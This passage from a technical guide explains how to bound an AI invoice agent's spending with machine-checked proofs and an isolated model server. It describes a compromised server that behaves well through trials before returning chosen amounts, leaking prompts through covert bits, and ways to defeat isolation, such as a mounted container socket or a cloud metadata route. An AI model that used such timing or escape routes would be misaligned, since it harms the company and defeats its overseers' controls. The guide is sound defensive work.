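The three theorems concern only money, not secrecy. An attacker who controls the server can read every prompt, including the invoice agent's, which contain prices and suppliers' names and bank details. A proof that treats the model as a mathematical function misses this loss, because a function that returns a number can reveal the prompt only through that number, while a program can also store prompts, compare them and send them elsewhere.

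The company can limit the damage by blocking all connections that the server tries to open. The server could still hide a few bits in each amount, as described earlier, or, if several people share the server, slip one user's text into another user's reply. Sending the server less data is more effective. The model doesn't need a supplier's account number to find the amount due, so the scaffold can remove the number from the prompt. With a hosted API, the provider sees whatever remains, so the company has to name the provider as trusted in any confidentiality claim.

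Prompts can also leak from an uncompromised server if it shares a GPU with other programs. Lin and colleagues used the *GPUBreach* attack to read secret encryption keys and a language model's weights from other processes' GPU memory. They also changed a single branch in NVIDIA's matrix library while it was in GPU memory, which cut the accuracy of image and other models from as much as 80% to 0%. The spending proof doesn't cover this kind of data theft, though it does cover the wrong answers.

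A compromised server can also plan ahead. It might answer correctly through three months of trials and then, in the fourth, start returning the exact remaining budget for invoices from an accomplice. It could work out that budget by adding up its earlier replies. The proof covers this case because each pass through the loop lets `a` take any value, whatever that value depends on. The invariant therefore holds for every sequence of amounts, including one planned months ahead using all the earlier replies. The loss is at most 10,000 euros a month, or 120,000 a year if nobody notices.

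Statistical claims are less robust. If the agent misread one invoice in a thousand during the trials, the company might multiply that rate by the typical invoice amount to estimate its average loss per invoice. This estimate assumes that later errors will resemble earlier ones, which is no longer true once someone is choosing the errors.

| Claim about the invoice agent | If an attacker controls the isolated server |
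|---|---|
| Payments stay within the monthly limit | Holds |
| The agent reaches the end of its inbox | Holds, with a limit on total time per reply |
| Each payment matches its invoice | Fails, and the proof never promised it |
| Errors stay as rare as they were in the trials | Fails |
| Invoices stay confidential | Fails |

### Signs of a false boundary

A diagram with two boxes and a line between them may describe a system in which the boxes share a great deal. A reviewer should look for these signs:

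| Sign | How it defeats the boundary |
|---|---|
| A download cache that the server can write to and the scaffold reads | The server can plant a pickle or Python file that a library in the scaffold later loads |
| A server that the scaffold starts as a child process | It inherits environment variables, which may include the bank key |
| The container runtime's control socket, mounted inside the server's container | Any program that can use the socket can start a new container with access to the host's files |
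| One account for the server and the scaffold | The server can usually overwrite the guard's files |
| The host's shared-memory area, opened to the server's container | The server may be able to change data that the scaffold is using |
| A route to the cloud provider's metadata address | The server may obtain credentials for the company's cloud account |
| One login key or deployment system for both machines | Whoever takes over the server may be able to log in to the scaffold's machine or replace its code |

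Some of these are easy to mistake for isolation. For example, a tool server that runs as a separate local program has its own memory, but *Agent libOS* notes that it runs as native code under the host's account. It can therefore do nearly everything the agent's runtime can.

To test the boundary, the reviewer can log in to the server's virtual machine or container as its administrator, since an attacker may gain the same access. They then list the mounted folders, environment variables and sockets, try to connect to the bank and the scaffold, and try to write to each file the scaffold reads. Every connection and write should fail. The company should repeat the test after each change to the deployment, because mounting one shared folder to speed up a slow download can undo the boundary.

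## Verify or harden what has to stay trusted

Once the model server runs in its own virtual machine, the spending limit no longer depends on vLLM or llama.cpp. It still depends on the reply parser, the client library, Python, the hypervisor and the program that checked the proof. The company can't put these behind the boundary, because they run beside the guard, enforce the boundary or check the proof. It can only collect evidence about them, and some kinds of evidence support much stronger premises than others:

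| Method | What the proof may then assume | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof of the code | The code meets its contract for every input | The checker, the model of the machine, and whether the contract is the right one |
| Bounded model checking | The same, for runs up to a stated length | Longer runs |
| Memory-safe language | The code doesn't write outside its own objects | Intended effects such as `eval()`, code marked unsafe, and the language's runtime |
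| Fuzzing | Nothing new, but there is a reason to trust the component | Every input that nobody tried |
| Audit | Nothing new, but there is a reason to trust the component | Whatever the reviewers missed |
| Signature on a model file | The holder of a certain key signed this file | Whether the file is harmless |

### Remove code before verifying it

The scaffold currently uses an HTTP client library to talk to the model server. The company can move that library into the server's virtual machine by writing a small adapter that runs there. The scaffold then opens a plain connection to the adapter, sends the prompt and reads at most six bytes. The adapter handles HTTP and JSON and passes on only the text of the reply. An attacker who takes over the adapter can still only send bytes to the scaffold, so the spending limit doesn't depend on trusting the adapter.

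The scaffold turns each byte into one character and passes the result to `parse_amount`, which rejects anything longer than five characters. The bank's client library probably contains HTTP code too, but a hostile model server can no longer send it anything.

### A parser with 177,155 cases

`parse_amount` distinguishes eleven kinds of character, which are the ten digits and everything else. Only replies of one to five characters reach its loop, so 11 + 11² + 11³ + 11⁴ + 11⁵ = 177,155 replies cover every case the loop can meet. A test program can run them all within a minute. The result is as good as a proof, provided that the code treats all non-digits alike. A reviewer can confirm this from the one line that tests for non-digits. Because the test runs on the same Python interpreter as the agent, it also checks how that interpreter behaves on these replies, which a proof about an idealised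 Python would not.

Bounded model checking extends this idea to programs with too many inputs to enumerate. The tool translates all runs up to a fixed number of loop passes into one logical formula, and a solver searches for an input that breaks the property. If the solver finds none and the loop can't run past the bound, as in `parse_amount`, the property holds for every input.

The largest recent trial of the method concerns Rust's standard library, which has about 34,000 functions. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that contributors had written 725 test set-ups by hand for the model checker Kani before progress levelled off. A tool then generated 16,748 more, each calling one function with arbitrary inputs. Kani verified 11,970 of them (71%) against faults such as out-of-bounds access. A failure among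 the rest isn't necessarily a bug, because some functions are meant to be safe only if the caller meets certain conditions. But 4,645 of the set-ups are for functions marked unsafe, where Rust's guarantees don't apply, so a client library written in Rust still depends on some code that nobody has proved safe.

For richer formats, a company can generate a verified parser. EverParse, from Microsoft Research, takes a description of a binary format and produces C code with a machine-checked proof that the parser stays inside its buffer, accepts exactly the inputs the description allows, and reads no byte twice. The last property prevents the shared-memory attack described earlier. EverParse would suit an agent whose parsing host sends the guard structured requests, but it isn't necessary for parsing five digits.

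Another approach is to translate an existing Rust parser into Lean. According to Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, engineers can then prove that the parser never crashes on malformed input and reads only a limited amount of it. The translation doesn't cover unsafe code or calls into outside libraries. When translation fails, the company's engineers rewrite the core of the function by hand and verify the rewrite. The proof then applies to the rewrite, so someone has to trust that the rewrite matches the code in use.

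### The 123 libraries

Until recently, verifying a general-purpose library took years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Each library already had fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software. The researchers turned each test's expected outcome into a formal statement about the compiled test program, Claude wrote the proof, and the Rocq proof assistant checked it.

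Claude's proofs show that 239 test programs exit without a crash, memory error or failed assertion on any input under 64 MB. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the assumptions: each program runs in a single thread, contains all its libraries in one file, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on a modelled RISC-V processor with modelled Linux behaviour. Library code that the test programs don't run may still have bugs.

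Software that loads models would benefit most from formal verification, but OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) names two components that don't load weights, the XML parser libexpat and the Linux kernel's copy of the compression code zlib. A company shouldn't assume that Anthropic's project covers llama.cpp, SentencePiece or the SafeTensors reader unless the published proofs include that library.

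A proof of this kind about a weight reader would not cover most weight files, because 64 MB holds only 32 million weights at two bytes each, and language models have billions. It would also miss faults like the race condition in llama.cpp's idle option, because it assumes a single thread. A size bound suits replies much better, because the scaffold can refuse any reply above 65,536 bytes before passing it to a library.

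A no-crash theorem also covers only part of the frame condition. It rules out stray writes, but a parser that passed text to `eval()` could run an attacker's expression and still exit normally. To use such a theorem in the invoice proof, the company would have to show separately that the library opens no files, starts no programs and makes no connections.

The project provides strong evidence that fuzzing can miss many errors. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors in these libraries that years of automated tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat (CVE-2026-56132). The proof for those libraries covers only the repaired code, so it doesn't apply to older versions, which also lack the fixes.

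*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. Leip's team proved a security property of a complete x86 program linked with glibc, from start to exit. This is harder than with the simpler library used on RISC-V, partly because glibc picks routines to suit the processor. The text-comparison routine it chose on their machine has 316 instructions, compared with 14 in the simpler library.

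The theorem assumes one specific processor model, a kernel that never refuses requests for memory, and no outside interference with the process. The last assumption is again a frame condition. Proofs about machine code still depend on it, but it is easier to believe when the scaffold shares its machine with little else.

### lean-zip and its runtime

lean-zip is a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems guarantees that, for data under a gigabyte, decompressing the compressor's output returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a researcher removed the theorems and documentation, so that the code no longer looked verified, and gave it to a Claude agent to attack in April 2026. Sixteen fuzzers ran 105,823,818 tests in about 19 hours.

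The tests found no memory errors in lean-zip's verified code, but they exposed two faults outside what the proofs covered. A 156-byte ZIP file is enough to trigger either. One was in lean-zip's archive reader, which had no proofs. The reader passed on the compressed data size stated in the file without checking it against the file's actual length, so a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop.

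The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. For n = 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then read the file into them with no effective limit. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and a fix was still pending when the researcher published the result.

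Only 24 of the 2^64 possible sizes cause the sum to wrap. A fuzzer that picked sizes uniformly would need about 8 × 10^17 attempts to hit one. Fuzzers find such faults because developers program them to try extreme values, so a large number of runs without a failure is weak evidence that the code is free of a fault nobody thought to target.

A guard written in Lean, like LEANGUARD's policy runtime, depends on the same C++ code. An attacker could exploit the overflow only if they could choose how much data the guard reads, which they can't do if the scaffold always requests six bytes.

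The result also shows why the company has to read the theorem as well as check its proof. The round-trip theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed. An attacker can send data that no compressor produced, so the invoice proof would need a different theorem that covers every input.

### Python underneath the scaffold

In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean, compare each translation with real Python on at least 50,000 inputs, and prove at least one theorem about it. A second agent then reviewed the work. By November, the agents had completed 4,071 functions, about 16% of the interpreter and its library. They had also written 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

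The 55 faults are less of a concern for the invoice agent because they arise from running particular Python code. A supplier controls up to six bytes of the scaffold's input, but not its code. A plug-in or library that runs arbitrary Python in the same process could trigger the faults.

Many of the first proofs were correct but useless. In an early review, fewer than half of the functions checked passed. One theorem was that a function never returns a negative number, which is also true of a function that always crashes. Other proofs were wrong about real Python because the copy was too simple. In the copy of the JSON encoder, for instance, requests for memory always succeeded.

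Whether a weak theorem is useful depends on the proof that cites it. A `parse_amount` that always returned 0 would meet every requirement of the spending limit, but no supplier would be paid. The company should therefore write down separately that `1250` gives 1,250, and test it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, choosing the model and the specification becomes the difficult part. They still recommend formalization for finding bugs, and give the example of an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalize Anthropic's software kit for building agents and got 16 proposed fixes.

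A company could also avoid the standard Python interpreter. According to OpenNET, Anthropic's project produced an interpreter for a subset of Python, written in Rust and verified with Verus. It matched the standard interpreter on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs, and the differences were known edge cases. The guard is simple enough that it might run on it, but the bank's client library probably wouldn't.

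### The proof checker

On July 28, 2026, Lean's developers repaired a flaw in the kernel, the core that checks every Lean proof. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that a malicious program running while Lean processed a file could get the kernel to accept a proof of `False`, from which every theorem follows. Comparator, a tool for validating proofs from strangers, didn't prevent this.

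A second checker, nanoda, had been written separately and lacked the flaw, but it had a bug of its own. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel flaw, wrote a proof that exploited both flaws at once. Running two independently written checkers catches accidental errors well, but it helps less than one might expect against someone who studies both.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes another contradiction, in Lean versions up to 4.33.1. For a text slice at an enormous position, Lean's logic gave an empty text, but the compiled code gave the whole original text. A proof that used both results could establish any statement. The kernel was not at fault. Such a proof needs `native_decide`, a command that accepts the result of compiled code as a proof step, and its use appears as an extra axiom when Lean lists a theorem's dependencies.

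How much these flaws matter depends on who wrote the proof. An engineer who proves the invoice invariant by hand has no reason to attack the kernel, and a colleague can read the argument in a few minutes. If an AI agent or an outside vendor supplies a million lines, nobody can read them, so the company should check the proof with current versions of both Lean and nanoda, in a virtual machine without credentials, and reject any axiom it doesn't recognize.

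### Signatures on model files

To sign a model, its publisher computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes with a private key. A user can then use the matching public key to check that no file has changed since. The signature has to cover the configuration, tokenizer and template files as well as the weights, because any of them can carry an attack.

A valid signature shows that someone with the signing key approved these exact bytes. Requiring one would stop an attacker who had stolen only the publisher's model hub password. It wouldn't stop a dishonest publisher, or an honest one who had fine-tuned somebody else's poisoned pickle file and signed the result. An old model with a known flaw would also pass, because its signature is still valid. Checking the file against a recorded hash would accept only the exact copy the company chose.

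The spending limit doesn't depend on the signature, since the isolated server is allowed to run any program. The signature supports other claims, such as that the model in use is the one the company tested for accuracy. The company should check hashes and signatures before any other program opens the files, because a pickle file can run code as it loads.

### Where the regress stops

A sceptic could object that all this only moves the problem. The guard's proof relies on a checker, the checker on a compiler and a processor, and each of these has had bugs. The objection is correct that trust never reaches zero. It would defeat the method only if the parts that remain were as likely to fail as the parts that the company removed, and they can be compared:

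| Part | Size | Who can send it hostile input | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model server and its libraries (removed) | Hundreds of thousands of lines | Publisher, suppliers, anyone who can reach a port | More than 15 flaws in vLLM and llama.cpp since mid-2025 |
| Amount parser | 9 lines | Suppliers and the server | All 177,155 cases can be tested |
| Python | Hundreds of thousands of lines of C and a large library | The server, six bytes at a time | About 55 serious bugs, which need particular Python code |
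| Hypervisor and host | Very large | Someone who already controls the server's virtual machine | Three KVM escapes in 2026 |
| Proof checker | A small kernel | The proof's author | One kernel flaw in July 2026, now repaired |

Code size alone wouldn't show whether isolation helps, because the hypervisor and its host contain more code than the model server. But the company already trusted an operating system and Python before isolation. Isolation adds only the hypervisor, which a supplier can attack only after taking over the server through some other flaw, whereas one flaw in a tokenizer was enough before.

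Other projects also greatly reduce how much a reader has to review. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved security properties of the machine code of Signal's messaging library with about 6.5 million lines of Lean. A reader who trusts the checker needs to review only the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, about 250 times fewer. That is still a lot to review, and a mistake in those lines could make the theorem worthless.

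The track record also favours verified code, though the samples are small. The faults found in lean-zip and the 16 bugs found around the three verified distributed systems were all outside the parts covered by proofs. A company can reasonably stop when verifying another layer would cost more than the expected losses it would prevent. With a limit of 10,000 euros a month, it would stop well before verifying the processor. A second limit, enforced by the bank, would protect against many of the remaining failures at almost no cost.

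### The written trust statement

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the property proved and list what must be trusted for the proof to hold. The Ethereum Foundation has published such a list for SP1, a system that proves a program ran correctly. The list includes the model of the processor, the tools that translate code into Lean, the theorem statements and the axioms. The Foundation adds that Lean's runtime would belong on the list if anyone executed the Lean code, but nobody does in that project.

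For the invoice agent in two virtual machines, with the adapter, the claim is that no more than 10,000 euros leaves the account in a month, whatever program runs in the server's virtual machine. The statement beside it could look like this:

| Component | Version or hash | Treatment | Evidence | What reopens the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | Commit hash | Verified | Machine-checked proof of the invariant | Any change to the code or to `LIMIT` |
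| Amount parser | Commit hash | Verified | Proof for all strings, and the test of 177,155 cases | A change to the code, or a new Python version |
| Code that reads the six bytes | Commit hash | Trusted | Tests with late, missing and oversized replies | A change to the code |
| Proof checkers | Release numbers | Trusted | Two checkers agree, and the list of axioms is as expected | A soundness flaw in either |
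| Python and the scaffold's operating system | Release numbers | Trusted | Partial proofs by Andrews and Zhang, and the parser test on this release | A new release or CVE |
| Hypervisor, host and GPU confinement | Release numbers and hardware model | Trusted | Failed attempts to reach the scaffold from the server as its administrator | A new release, a CVE, or any new shared folder or device |
| Network rules | Hash of the rule file | Trusted | Failed attempts to reach the bank from the server | Any edit |
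| Bank's client library | Release number | Trusted | Fuzzing with malformed bank responses | A new release or CVE |
| Saved spending record | Commit hash of the storage code | Trusted | Restart tests, including one where the file fails to open | A change to the storage code or the disk |
| Server and adapter | Release number and commit hash | Isolated | The same attempts from inside the server | A new version, since installing it may change the boundary |
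| Model files | Hash of every file | Isolated, with the weights abstracted | Hashes match the approved copy | A new file, which requires new accuracy trials but leaves the limit intact |

A trigger for review has to name an event that somebody will notice. CVE records alone are too slow, as the Transformers flaw showed. The backlog of unpatched vulnerabilities is also growing. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects by November 2, and knew of patches for 629. The company should review every new release of a trusted component without waiting for a security label.

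The scaffold can automate part of this by comparing installed versions and file hashes with the statement at startup and refusing to pay anything if they differ. This catches unreviewed routine updates, but an attacker who controls the scaffold's machine could disable the comparison. After a mismatch, someone collects the evidence in the affected row again, and reruns the verifier if the guard, the parser or the contract has changed.
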